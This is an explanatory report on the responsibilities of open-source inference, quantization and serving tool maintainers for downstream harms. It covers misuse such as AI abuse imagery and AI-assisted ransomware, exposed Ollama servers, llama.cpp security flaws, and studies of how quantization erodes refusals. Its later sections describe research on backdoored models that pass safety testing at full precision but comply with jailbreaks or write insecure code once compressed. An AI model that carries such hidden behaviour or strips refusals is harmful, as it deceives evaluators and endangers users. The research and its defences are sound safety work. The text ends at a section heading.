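# Responsibilities of Open-Source Inference and Serving Tool Maintainers for Downstream AI Harms

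## What do inference, quantization and serving tools do, and who maintains them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference, and it requires software as well as the weights. Much of this software is open source, which means anyone may read the code, change it and publish the changed copy, called a fork. A runtime, or inference engine, loads the weights and does the arithmetic. A serving tool wraps a runtime and makes it available to users or other programs, on one machine or over a network. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A quantizer is either the software that does this or a person who does it and shares the result.

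Maintainers are the people and organisations that decide what goes into a software project and publish its releases. They give the software away, and some of the people who use it do harm with its outputs. Such harm is "downstream" of the project, whether the user ran the software directly or inside another product. What maintainers owe to the people harmed depends a good deal on what the software does with a prompt and who the maintainers are.

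### From a weights file to an answer

Suppose someone asks a chat program installed on their laptop how to get into a locked phone. The phone might be their own, a dead parent's or a stranger's.

The program has already loaded the weights, so it has all of them and the model's declared name. On laptops the usual file format is GGUF, which the llama.cpp project created to store the weights with a description of the model's structure, its vocabulary and other settings. The program could compute a fingerprint of the file and refuse to load anything on a blocklist. But a fingerprint matches only an exact copy, and inspecting the weights doesn't reveal whether somebody has retrained the model to stop refusing requests.

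Next the program puts the question into the format the developer trained the model on. A chat template, a short script, marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It also starts the conversation with the system prompt, a block of standing instructions ("answer briefly", "decline medical questions") that the user may never see. The program then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. At this stage the software has the whole conversation in plain text and can change any of it, by supplying a default system prompt, dropping the one it received, or applying a different template. Small mistakes here can badly degrade the answer. Willison, in *9 posts tagged “georgi-gerganov”*, reproduces a comment from March 2026 in which Georgi Gerganov, who wrote llama.cpp, attributed most of the problems people have with local models to templates,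 prompt construction and the programs around the model. Gerganov described "a long chain of components", fragile and "developed by different parties". This makes it harder to assign blame as well as to debug, since a bad answer may start in a part that the other maintainers neither wrote nor tested.

Then comes the heavy computation. The runtime passes the tokens through the model's layers, mostly by multiplying large matrices, and ends up with one score for every token in the vocabulary. It keeps intermediate results for the earlier text in a key-value cache, so that it need not work them out again. A standard formula turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

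$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user or the software sets the temperature $T$. The program can also alter this step, for example by lowering an unwanted token's score so far that the token never appears. It can't judge what the text means unless someone adds a second model to do that. The runtime performs the same calculations on the same words whether the phone's owner or the thief types them.

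The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their chances at a temperature of 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, so the software picks the highest-scoring token more often. Sampler settings therefore alter the output even when the weights and the prompt stay the same. If the most likely first token begins a refusal, a higher temperature makes the answer more likely to start some other way.

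Finally, the program converts the tokens back to text and sends it to the chat window, or to another program through a local interface. This interface is typically a network address that works only on that machine. The complete answer passes through the serving tool. A maintainer could add a filter at this step or any earlier one, but anyone with the source code could remove it.

The program receives no reliable information along this path about who is typing or why. On a laptop it has at most an account name, while on a shared server it may have a network address or an access key, which identifies a customer but not their purpose. The user can state a purpose in the prompt, but nothing checks whether it is true.

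The maintainers have even less information to judge by, because the text normally never reaches them. The official llama.cpp site advertises "no telemetry, no limits", telemetry being the automatic reporting of usage to a developer. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) count the same property as a risk, because models on local hardware are harder to monitor than models on a deployer's servers, or impossible to monitor, and a malicious user can adapt one and produce harmful content unobserved. Both descriptions are right, since the privacy that protects a company's documents also hides misuse.

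### The memory arithmetic of quantization

Most of this matters outside data centres only because the models can fit on ordinary computers. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes when each weight is stored at 16 bits (two bytes), and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits (half a byte). In general, the size in gigabytes is the number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

| Weights | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
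|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | about 203 GB |

Running a model takes around 20 per cent more memory than its weights alone, according to a rule of thumb from Solaiman and colleagues. That brings the 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits to just under 5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The largest model in the table is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that it needs at least eleven Nvidia H100 processors at 16 bits and eight at 8 bits. The hardware would cost at least $300,000 at 16 bits and $200,000 at 8 bits. Long conversations need more memory, and at the model's full length of 128,000 tokens, the key-value cache alone takes about 123 gigabytes.

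Quantization is a kind of rounding. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so a common method divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale factor for each block. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.37 is stored as the whole number 4, and the runtime reads it back as 0.4. One of llama.cpp's simpler formats stores a 16-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, so it uses 4.5 bits per weight instead of 4. This overhead helps explain why the file Willison made from a 7-billion-weight model in March 2023 was 4 gigabytes rather than the 3.5 that 4 bits per weight would give. Each rounding error is small, but together they can change a model's behaviour, including its refusals.

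Quantization saves memory at run time only if the runtime can compute with the compressed weights. Transformers, a widely used model library from the company Hugging Face, has been able to open GGUF files since May 2024, but it expanded every weight on loading, so a 4-bit file took up its full uncompressed size in memory. In September 2026 its developers added support for keeping the weights packed, at first only for Apple processors and one family of models, as a post on a Korean PyTorch forum explains, *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (2026). The quantizer and runtime therefore have to work together, even where different people maintain them.

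### Five kinds of project

llama.cpp is an engine library, which is to say code that other programmers build into their own products. Sun (2026), in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*, names three well-known applications that run on its engine: Ollama, LM Studio and Jan. Gerganov released it in March 2023 to run a language model on a MacBook at 4 bits, with a note that it "was hacked in an evening". It is no longer one programmer's experiment. In February 2026 Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which also runs a very large model hub (a website that hosts model files for download). Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, treats the move as an acquisition. When version 1.0.0 came out on 13 November 2026, Bevenius (2026), in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, announced it on Hugging Face's blog, and EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases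 llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026) described the developers as Hugging Face's own team.

So a company now supports the core work, while outsiders still contribute code. The project sells no hosted service, though its parent company sells hosted inference. It is also no longer just a library. Its site offers a one-line installer, a command that starts a local server, and pages where newcomers can pick a first model.

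vLLM is a production server engine, and PyTorch's *vLLM* page describes it as built for large-scale traffic in data centres. The typical user is a company that installs it on rented or owned machines and sells or offers answers to its own customers. That company can identify its account holders and read their prompts if it chooses to. vLLM's maintainers can do neither.

vLLM formally belongs to a foundation. A laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the first version in 2023, and the university gave the project to the Linux Foundation in July 2024. vLLM (2024) told its users at the time that "no one party will have exclusive control" over its future, and the PyTorch Foundation (2025) took the project in May 2025. Fewer people direct it day to day. vLLM's *Governance Process* names five lead maintainers, who decide when the core maintainers cannot agree. Redpoint's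 investor page *Inferact (vLLM)* lists three of them (Woosuk Kwon, Simon Mo and Kaichao You) among the four founders of Inferact, a company that intends to make money from vLLM. According to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026), Inferact raised $150 million at a valuation of $800 million, and its founders have hinted at a paid version that would run on the company's own infrastructure.

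The project has other support, though the cash amounts are much smaller. The donation platform Open Collective lists $100,000 from the investment firm Sequoia and $20,000 from The House Fund. vLLM's *Sponsors* page lists AMD, Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and others as donors of computing time. Inferact does not have exclusive control, and more than 2,000 developers have contributed code. Still, a change that the three founders disliked would probably be hard to get accepted.

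Ollama is a desktop application with its own catalogue of models. A user types a model's name, and the program downloads the file and starts the model. A company has run the project from the start. Its chief executive, Morgan (2026), writes in *I'm the cofounder of the world’s largest platform to run open models* that about 10 million developers use Ollama each month and that 85 per cent of the Fortune 500 have it on desktops. These are the company's own figures, from an article that also promotes open models to business customers.

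To provide that convenience, Ollama makes some choices for its users. NobodyWho's *Notes on "Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama"* (2026) describes an Ollama package as a GGUF file, a file of sampler settings, and a chat template that Ollama has translated into a different template language. NobodyWho, which makes a competing library, reads this as an attempt to lock users in. That motive is open to doubt, but anyone can check the description of the format by opening a package. Ollama therefore sets the defaults for several of the steps that the question about the phone passed through. It also offers Ollama Cloud, a hosted service on which prompts leave the user's machine, so the usual point that maintainers never handle the text does not apply to that part of the business. It is unclear how much of Ollama's money comes from investors, business contracts or the cloud service.

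The fourth case is a person, bartowski, who publishes quantized copies of other people's models on Hugging Face's hub. The Korean forum post lists this account beside Unsloth, LM Studio Community and llama.cpp's own team as sources of GGUF files at several levels of compression, and cites a Hugging Face figure of millions of downloads for GGUF models overall. Such a publisher needs to write hardly any code, because the work consists of downloading the original weights, running a converter and uploading the results. The publisher still decides which models to convert, how far to compress them, whether to correct a faulty template, and whether to include versions from which somebody has removed the refusals. The hub stores and delivers the files, and the people who download them run the models themselves, so there is no hosted service in the ordinary sense. It is unclear what funds the time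 and computing.

FaceFusion, an open-source face-swapper, is an example of a single-purpose image tool. The user supplies a photograph of one person and a picture or video of another. The program finds the face in each frame, generates a replacement with the features of the person in the photograph, and blends it in. The user doesn't need to write a prompt. An independent developer started the project in 2023. Its current funding and any income from hosted versions are hard to establish from outside, which is common for tools of this type.

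Maintainers of a face-swapping tool can foresee more about its outputs than maintainers of a text engine, who can't know whether the next output will be a poem or a threat. The face-swapper's maintainers know that nearly every output will show a person's face where it never was, but not whether that person agreed. Solaiman and colleagues note that people, including minors, have used deepfake applications to make sexual images of others without consent, and that some of the victims were also minors.

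These projects also depend on one another, since Ollama took code from llama.cpp and bartowski's files need a runtime that reads GGUF. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "chokepoint" for a place where a small number of organisations control the flow of something that others need, and draws on older scholarship which holds that supply chains are not "neutral conduits". Its data are densest around large model developers, so it offers little direct evidence about small software projects. llama.cpp looks like a chokepoint by that description because many applications depend on it. But its users can freely copy its code, whereas a chip factory's customers cannot copy the factory. According to NobodyWho, Ollama forked llama.cpp in about 2025 and built its own engine from the parts it liked.

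Are inference, quantization and serving tools conduits or control points? A conduit passes on other people's material without choosing or changing it. A control point is a place between the model developer and the user where someone can impose a safety measure that will hold.

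## What harms involve locally run models, and what do the tools contribute?

Whether a tool acted as a conduit depends on what it added to the harm. In cases of misuse, the software only ran a model for someone who intended harm. In cases involving defaults, the software's default settings or documentation made harm more likely. In cases involving defects, a flaw in the software meant people could get hurt even though nobody had asked the model for anything harmful.

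One incident can involve more than one kind of harm. If a stranger finds a badly configured server and uses it to write scam emails, the server's owner and the people who receive the emails suffer different harms, and the tool contributes differently to each. Considering each victim separately is usually clearer.

### Misuse

The best-documented misuse of local models is making sexual images of children. In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation legally permitted to view such material, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts put 65 per cent of the videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the criminal videos made without AI.

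The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. That is about 2.8 times the average rate for 2025. (Subtracting the videos from the earlier total gives 4,586 images for 2025, slightly more than the 4,512 reported here.) Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex, and some images showed children under two. Children have also sent a British removal service more reports of faked explicit images of themselves in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (bdnews24.com, 2026).

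The IWF counts what its analysts find, whatever software produced it, so none of these figures is a count of images made offline. The link to local models comes from what the analysts see on offenders' forums, where open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own machine, accept any prompt and have no moderation. Offenders advise one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear being identified, and some forums ban people who try to use such services. In December 2025 the analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims and child actors. Such a model is often a small add-on file that adjusts a general image model, and it works without connecting to the site it came from. Much of this material stays on private devices or moves over encrypted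 networks, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

Every image made this way was generated with some runtime, but it is hard to tell which one. The IWF discusses image models and their add-ons but says little about the software that runs them. Image files sometimes carry metadata identifying the program that made them, but an offender can remove it. llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM mainly run text models, so most of these images are probably made with other projects' software.

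The evidence is thinner for sexual images of adults made without their consent. The largest episode IWF describes took place in South Korea in 2024, when coordinated groups on Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92 per cent of the victims, mostly girls and young women, and more than 80 per cent of the people arrested were teenagers. The episode shows how much damage such images do, but it is unclear how many of these were made with local tools, since hosted "nudify" apps can produce the same result.

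Malware that uses a local model has received much publicity but has few known victims so far. On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts or steals files so that an attacker can demand money. PromptLock contained prompts instead of finished malicious code, and a freely available language model wrote the scripts during the attack. SecurityWeek identified the model as gpt-oss:20b, which PromptLock reached through Ollama's interface. Ollama therefore had to be running already, one of several conditions that SecurityWeek thought few ordinary networks would meet.

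Two days after the announcement, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware, without marking it as academic work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that PromptLock did not work outside the laboratory. ESET had itself called the program a proof of concept, but described the threat behind it as "very real".

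Nobody lost any files to PromptLock, but in laboratory tests of the prototype across personal, enterprise and embedded environments, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (*Ransomware 3.0*, 2025) found that open-source models could write working ransomware components and keep an attack going from one step to the next. This is evidence that a local runtime can support such an attack, but not that criminals have chosen to use one.

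At least one real malware family uses a hosted model instead of a local one. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes how LameHug, also known as PROMPTSTEAL, sends requests to Hugging Face's hosted inference service, where a Qwen coding model helps it survey a machine and steal data. Hugging Face, which also employs llama.cpp's developers, can block an abusive customer of that service but not someone who runs llama.cpp locally. Most criminal use is more mundane. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* found attackers using language models to draft phishing emails and write ransom notes in the victim's language, and concluded that the models speed up criminal operations without transforming them.

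### Defaults and documentation

By default, Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so no other machine can send it a prompt. If the owner changes the address to 0.0.0.0, Ollama accepts connections on every network the computer belongs to and, where no firewall or router blocks them, from the whole internet. Ollama's documentation includes the question "How can I expose Ollama on my network?" The answer gives the default address and the name of the setting that changes it, but no warning about who else might then connect.

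The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 separate hosts in 130 countries. The researchers saw most of these hosts only intermittently, and 36 per cent exactly once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, or 13 per cent, produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations. Roughly 5,000 hosts combined high capability with an average uptime of 87 per cent.

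The total is therefore cumulative, and far fewer machines were open on any one day. Even the cumulative total is less than 2 per cent of the 10 million developers a month that Ollama's chief executive reports. The units differ, but the comparison suggests that most people keep the safe default or have some other protection.

More than 48 per cent of the hosts advertised tool calling, a model's ability to request actions from other software, such as reading a file or running code. SentinelOne rates tool calling without a password as the most severe risk in the group, because a stranger might get the machine to act as well as to write. This may overstate the danger for many hosts. The label describes the loaded model, so a host can advertise tool calling with no tools attached. The model usually only writes out a request, and the program that sent the prompt carries it out. If the owner has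 connected the model to private documents, however, an outsider might be able to extract them by asking for a summary.

The researchers found 201 hosts running a standard "uncensored" system prompt that removes the model's safety instructions. This count is a minimum, because they could read only the prompts that the interface returned. Reuters, in a story republished by Carrier Management, reported that system prompts were visible for roughly a quarter of the models observed, and the researchers judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harmful activity. Any harm that follows from an uncensored prompt belongs under misuse, because the owner chose to install it. The open port belongs under defaults and documentation, at least where the owner didn't understand what the setting would do.

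The researchers' scan showed which machines were reachable, which models they held and sometimes how their owners had configured them, but not what strangers asked them to do. Their list of dangers (spam, phishing and disinformation written at the owner's expense, or hostile traffic that appears to come from somebody's home) describes what an attacker could do. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne went further in the Reuters story and called some of the use "obviously criminal". That may well be true, but the published figures don't establish it.

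Attackers target servers like these. Akamai set up a decoy model server, or honeypot, and caught an intruder installing a program that combined a backdoor with a loader for cryptocurrency-mining software. The program could run commands with the same privileges as Ollama. Such an attack harms the machine's owner, and the harm doesn't depend on what the model writes.

Ollama's default address is a cautious choice, which is to the maintainers' credit, but it is also the only barrier. Once the owner changes it, anyone who can reach the port can use the model. SentinelOne found that the persistent hosts could be used without authentication, usage monitoring or billing controls. Someone who wants to use a desktop model from their phone can follow the documentation correctly and still expose the model to strangers if their network is badly configured. llama.cpp's bundled server has the same problem.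 According to *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), it runs without authentication unless the operator adds it, and operators typically have it listen on every network interface. Maintainers' defaults affect how many operators get access control wrong, even if the maintainers consider it the operator's job.

### Defects

In August 2026, Vladimir Tokarev and Ofek Itach of the security company Cyera presented ten memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp at DEF CON 34, a large hacking conference. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, languages in which a program has to release memory explicitly. If one part of the program keeps using memory after another part has released it, an attacker may be able to put their own data there first. Other flaws arise when the program uses a size given in a model file without checking it, and then reads or writes past the end of the memory it set aside.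 According to Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility*, an attacker could knock a service offline, get at private data or, at worst, take over the program that runs the model.

The two most serious flaws are in llama-server, the bundled server, and score 9.2 out of 10 under the current severity scale (8.1 under the older one). An attacker can reach them over the network only if the operator has turned on an option, off by default, that unloads the model when the server is idle. Even then, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, the request has to arrive in the brief period when the server is going to sleep. Tokarev and Itach demonstrated the underlying memory error on the server but did not take the server over. They do report running code of their choice in an older Android sample that other developers had copied into their apps.

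There is no sign that anyone has used these flaws to hurt people. The entry for the second server flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026), listed exploitation as "none" on 8 August, the day after the researchers published. The case still matters for responsibility because the maintainers knew about the flaws. Tokarev and Itach say they filed their first report in July 2025, and that it was closed without a fix the following January. They reported the server flaws around April 2026, with the same result about a month later. When they checked on 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including both of the serious ones. The researchers later published their own patches.

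This account comes from the researchers. The project's response to the Android flaws was better than "closed" suggests, because it had replaced the sample code three weeks before the reports arrived. The researchers consider that a partial fix, since the new code still has no locks at its lowest level.

Switching applications doesn't necessarily avoid such defects, because many popular ones share llama.cpp's engine. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, advises organisations to look for the library inside other software as well. An application that uses only the core library doesn't inherit a bug in the bundled server, but it may well inherit a mistake in how the library allocates memory or restores a saved session. Ollama has also had defects of its own, including a memory leak that Cyera had found earlier, which had a severity score of 9.1 and which an attacker could trigger without logging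 in. Such a flaw is much more dangerous on one of the 175,108 exposed hosts than on a laptop that accepts only local connections, so a poor default setting can greatly increase the damage from a defect.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Maintainers can reply to much of this that their particular tool made no difference to the harm. Many runtimes do the same job, and a person who couldn't use one would use another.

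The argument that any one runtime contributes little is strong for deliberate misuse, because attackers have alternatives. Cisco researchers who needed to run a model locally considered vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, and chose Ollama "mainly for its simplicity of use" (Cisco Talos, *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick*). Attackers have the same choice and can also use hosted services, as LameHug's operators did. Intezer lists other hosted services that accept requests without an account. Withdrawing a runtime after release would not help much either. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and the same is true of source code.

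The argument has limits even here. Tools that do the same job are not always equally easy to use. The IWF found that single applications now combine steps that used to take several tools and some technical skill, so people who would otherwise have given up can use them. Some offenders also would not have switched to a hosted service, because their forums forbid it. They could replace one local runtime with another, but they have no good substitute for local software as a whole.

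Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who misuse a certain runtime would have used a rival if it were unavailable (an invented figure, as nobody seems to have measured it). Removing that runtime would then prevent five harms in 100. If there are ten such runtimes, each project's maintainers can truthfully say that their software makes almost no difference, although the ten together make nearly all the difference to what people can do offline. Substitution is therefore a good reason not to blame one text engine for one scam, but it does not show that runtimes in general contribute nothing.

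The argument that users would just go to another project mostly fails for defaults, because someone who exposes a machine by accident was not looking for an insecure server. The relevant comparison is between Ollama as it is and Ollama with a password or a clear warning when the owner opens it to the network. Some owners would ignore the warning or turn off the password, and some of the 175,108 hosts must be public on purpose, though it is hard to know how many. But every owner who would have stopped at the warning is exposed because of how the tool works now.

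The argument that users could have chosen another tool also fails for defects. A company that runs llama-server could have picked a different engine, which might have had other bugs but not this one. If the existence of alternatives matters here, it counts against the maintainers, because the victim could have used something safer but had no way of knowing that. The argument is weaker still because several of the apparent alternatives contain the same engine.

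The two answers can both apply to one event, as with the scam emails sent from the badly configured server. The recipients would probably have received such emails anyway, because the sender could have found another model within minutes. But the server's owner, who paid for the electricity and whose files the sender could have accessed, would not have been harmed if the port had been closed.

Compression's contribution to these harms is less clear. SentinelOne found that 4-bit formats made up 72 per cent of the quantized and full-size models on the hosts it scanned, and a single format appeared on 48 per cent of the hosts. If storing a model at 4 bits makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests, the people who make and recommend those files have changed the model's behaviour, intentionally or not.

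## Does quantization weaken a model's safety training?

Quantization can weaken a model's safety training, and how much depends on the number of bits, the method and the model. At 5 bits per weight or more, most studies find little change in what a model refuses. At 2 bits, the loss of safety training is often serious. At 4 bits, the most common choice on the exposed servers that SentinelOne scanned, results range from no measurable effect to the loss of most refusals.

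Unlike a runtime, a quantizer replaces the weights, so the user gets a model that the original developer may never have tested.

### How rounding can undo a refusal

Rounding the weights 0.34, −0.16, 0.24 and −0.70 to 4 bits with a scale of 0.1 gives 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.7. The first three each drop by 0.04.

Suppose these four weights determine whether an answer opens with a refusal. (In a real model, this depends on a vast number of weights.) The model multiplies each weight by one of four numbers that represent the prompt, then adds the results. If the total is above zero, a refusal is the most likely opening.

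| Prompt | Numbers representing it | Total at full precision | Total at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 3, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Borderline | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.05 |

The model still refuses the plainly harmful request but no longer refuses the borderline one. The example exaggerates the effect because all three errors are downward, whereas in a large model most errors cancel out. If the errors had been upward, the model would refuse more than before.

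General ability can survive the same errors because, at most steps in an ordinary answer, one token is clearly the most likely, and a small shift doesn't change that. But a refusal may depend on one close decision at the start. Quantization methods also aim to match the original weights or outputs as closely as possible overall, without prioritizing refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) questions whether that goal is good enough for a deployed model.

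This explanation is plausible but unproven. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked for signs of it inside compressed models. The neurons that reacted most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But this was true of the compressed models in general and didn't predict which ones would stop refusing harmful prompts.

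### What the experiments found

Kadadekar's main experiment compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. An AI judge decided whether each answer was a refusal. Names such as Q4_K_M refer to GGUF formats. The digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight, and the last letter shows how many layers get more bits. AWQ and GPTQ are separate 4-bit methods that use sample text to guide the rounding.

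| Format | Files tested | Largest change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

In a separate count, ten files had refusal rates that fell by 11 to 68 points with little or no loss in text quality. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, and the other three were GGUF files at 2 or 3 bits. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals collapsed while the main quality score rose by more than 8 points, so someone checking only quality would have missed the problem.

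Kadadekar is an independent researcher working alone, and no human checked the labels. A second AI judge agreed with about 90 per cent of them, and its labels did not change any of the ten findings. The largest losses were in very small models, though Mistral 7B also lost 12 to 16 points under the same two methods. A 70-billion-weight model may not behave the same way.

The best evidence from human raters is more reassuring about 4-bit quantization. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 difficult questions. The linguists judged 7.4 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers unsafe at full precision, 7.8 per cent at 4 bits (using the QUIK method) and 13.5 per cent at 2 bits (using QUIP#). At 2 bits, answers that were gibberish or repetition also rose from 0.7 to 6.3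 per cent. A version with its refusals deliberately removed gave unsafe answers 37 per cent of the time, so 2-bit compression raised the unsafe rate about a fifth as much as deliberate removal did.

No method was safest for every model. On the same questions, with an AI judge, QUIK left Llama's safety score unchanged but lowered Mistral 7B's by 8.4 points, while AWQ lowered Llama's by 3.6 points and Mistral's by only 1.7. Kadadekar found that AWQ reduced the refusal rate of a Mistral model of the same size by far more, 16 points. Much of the gap may come from the difference in measures, since an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. The difficulty of the questions matters too. On the older and easier test from which Kharinaev and colleagues drew their questions, AWQ seemed to lower Llama's score by just 0.6 points.

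*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most alarming results. Llama 2 7B Chat originally complied with 0.3 per cent of harmful instructions. After 4-bit compression it complied with 17 to 42 per cent, depending on which of three methods was used, even though the data used in the process was harmless. With ten harmful examples instead, the rate rose to between 71 and 85 per cent.

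These three methods also fine-tune the model, or train it further, while compressing it. At 8 bits the rounding errors are about sixteen times smaller than at 4, yet the compliance rates with harmless data were only one or two points lower, so most of the damage probably came from the extra training rather than the rounding. This makes the result less relevant to someone producing ordinary GGUF files. They may use an importance matrix, a set of statistics from sample text that the program uses to identify which rounding errors matter most, but this involves no training.

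Chen and colleagues also report that a model quantized with AWQ, which does no fine-tuning, complied with harmful requests 42.4 per cent of the time. They measured this while changing the sampler settings to provoke harmful answers, and the uncompressed model complied 25.1 per cent of the time under the same settings. A fair estimate of AWQ's effect there is the difference, about 17 percentage points.

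Safety worsened below 4 bits with every method tested. With AQLM, one of the methods that use fine-tuning, compliance rose from 18.5 per cent at 4 bits to 28.6 per cent at 3 bits and 40.1 per cent at 2 bits.

Older studies disagree about whether quantization makes models more or less safe. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) cites work in which moderate quantization made models harder to trick, and other work in which it made them more vulnerable to direct attacks. In the paper's own tests in English, Korean and Arabic, safety suffered more outside English. Most published figures cover only English, so they may understate the problem in other languages.

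A model's overall refusal rate can also stay almost the same when changes in both directions offset each other. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested 320 harmful prompts on models with unchanged weights and a compressed key-value cache. With the cache at 4 bits, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 per cent, but the model answered a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused and refused others it had previously answered. For Gemma 2 9B, the share of previously refused prompts that it answered was only 0.4 per cent at 4 bits but 92 per cent at 2 bits. Cache compression is a runtime setting, so the runtime's maintainers control the default and the warnings, and the publisher of a model file can do nothing about it.

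The choice of model still affects refusals more than compression does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models at full precision refused between 10 and 75 per cent of harmful medical requests. That range was wider than the change compression caused in any of them. Quantizing Qwen 2.5 7B to 4 bits lowered its refusal rate from 37.3 to 30.7 per cent, although it kept its medical accuracy better than the other models did.

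### Models that misbehave only once compressed

The damage described so far is accidental, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately, because rounding discards information. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same 4-bit model. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can use this to publish a model that behaves well at full precision, so that anyone who examines it finds nothing wrong, but behaves badly after someone quantizes it.

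That first attack worked only on simple rounding schemes. GGUF's most popular formats search for the best scale for each block of weights, which makes the outcome harder for an attacker to predict. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that this extra complexity is not enough protection, because one doctored model could misbehave in all nine GGUF formats tested.

One of their doctored models was based on Llama 3.2 1B. Attempts to get round the genuine model's safety training succeeded 20 per cent of the time. Against the doctored model, they succeeded 4 per cent of the time at full precision, which made it look safer than the original, and 92 per cent of the time in the Q4_K_M format. The doctored model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by about one point. In another experiment, a doctored Llama 3.1 8B wrote code with no detectable security flaws 99.9 per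 cent of the time before quantization and 20 per cent afterwards.

Egashira and colleagues assume the person quantizing the model is honest. A publisher like bartowski could convert a doctored model faithfully, describe the process accurately, and still deliver the harmful version to users. But the attacker must first persuade people to convert the doctored model, which is much easier with an obscure variant than with an official release from Meta or Google.

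According to *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), the attack's conditions for success include security testing at full precision followed by compression on the user's own machine, so the version tested is not the version used. Neumann and Singh describe a similar gap in AI audits generally in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. Auditors examine the original model or the finished application, but rarely how the parts in between interact.

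Testing the compressed file would expose a model that had lost its refusals, but wouldn't reliably expose a narrower trick. In one of the GGUF experiments, the compressed model worked the name of a fast-food chain into most of its answers, and a tester counting refusals would have had no reason to look for that.

One defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before compressing them, which disrupts the attacker's careful adjustments. This worked in the GGUF experiments, but Llama 3.1 8B began to lose ability at a noise level that Qwen 2.5 3B tolerated well, so a publisher would have to tune the noise level for each model. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the changes that compression makes inside a model. It doesn't assume that anyone knows whether or how the model is compromised, which is realistic because publishers of converted files normally don't know.

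### What a quantizer could reasonably do

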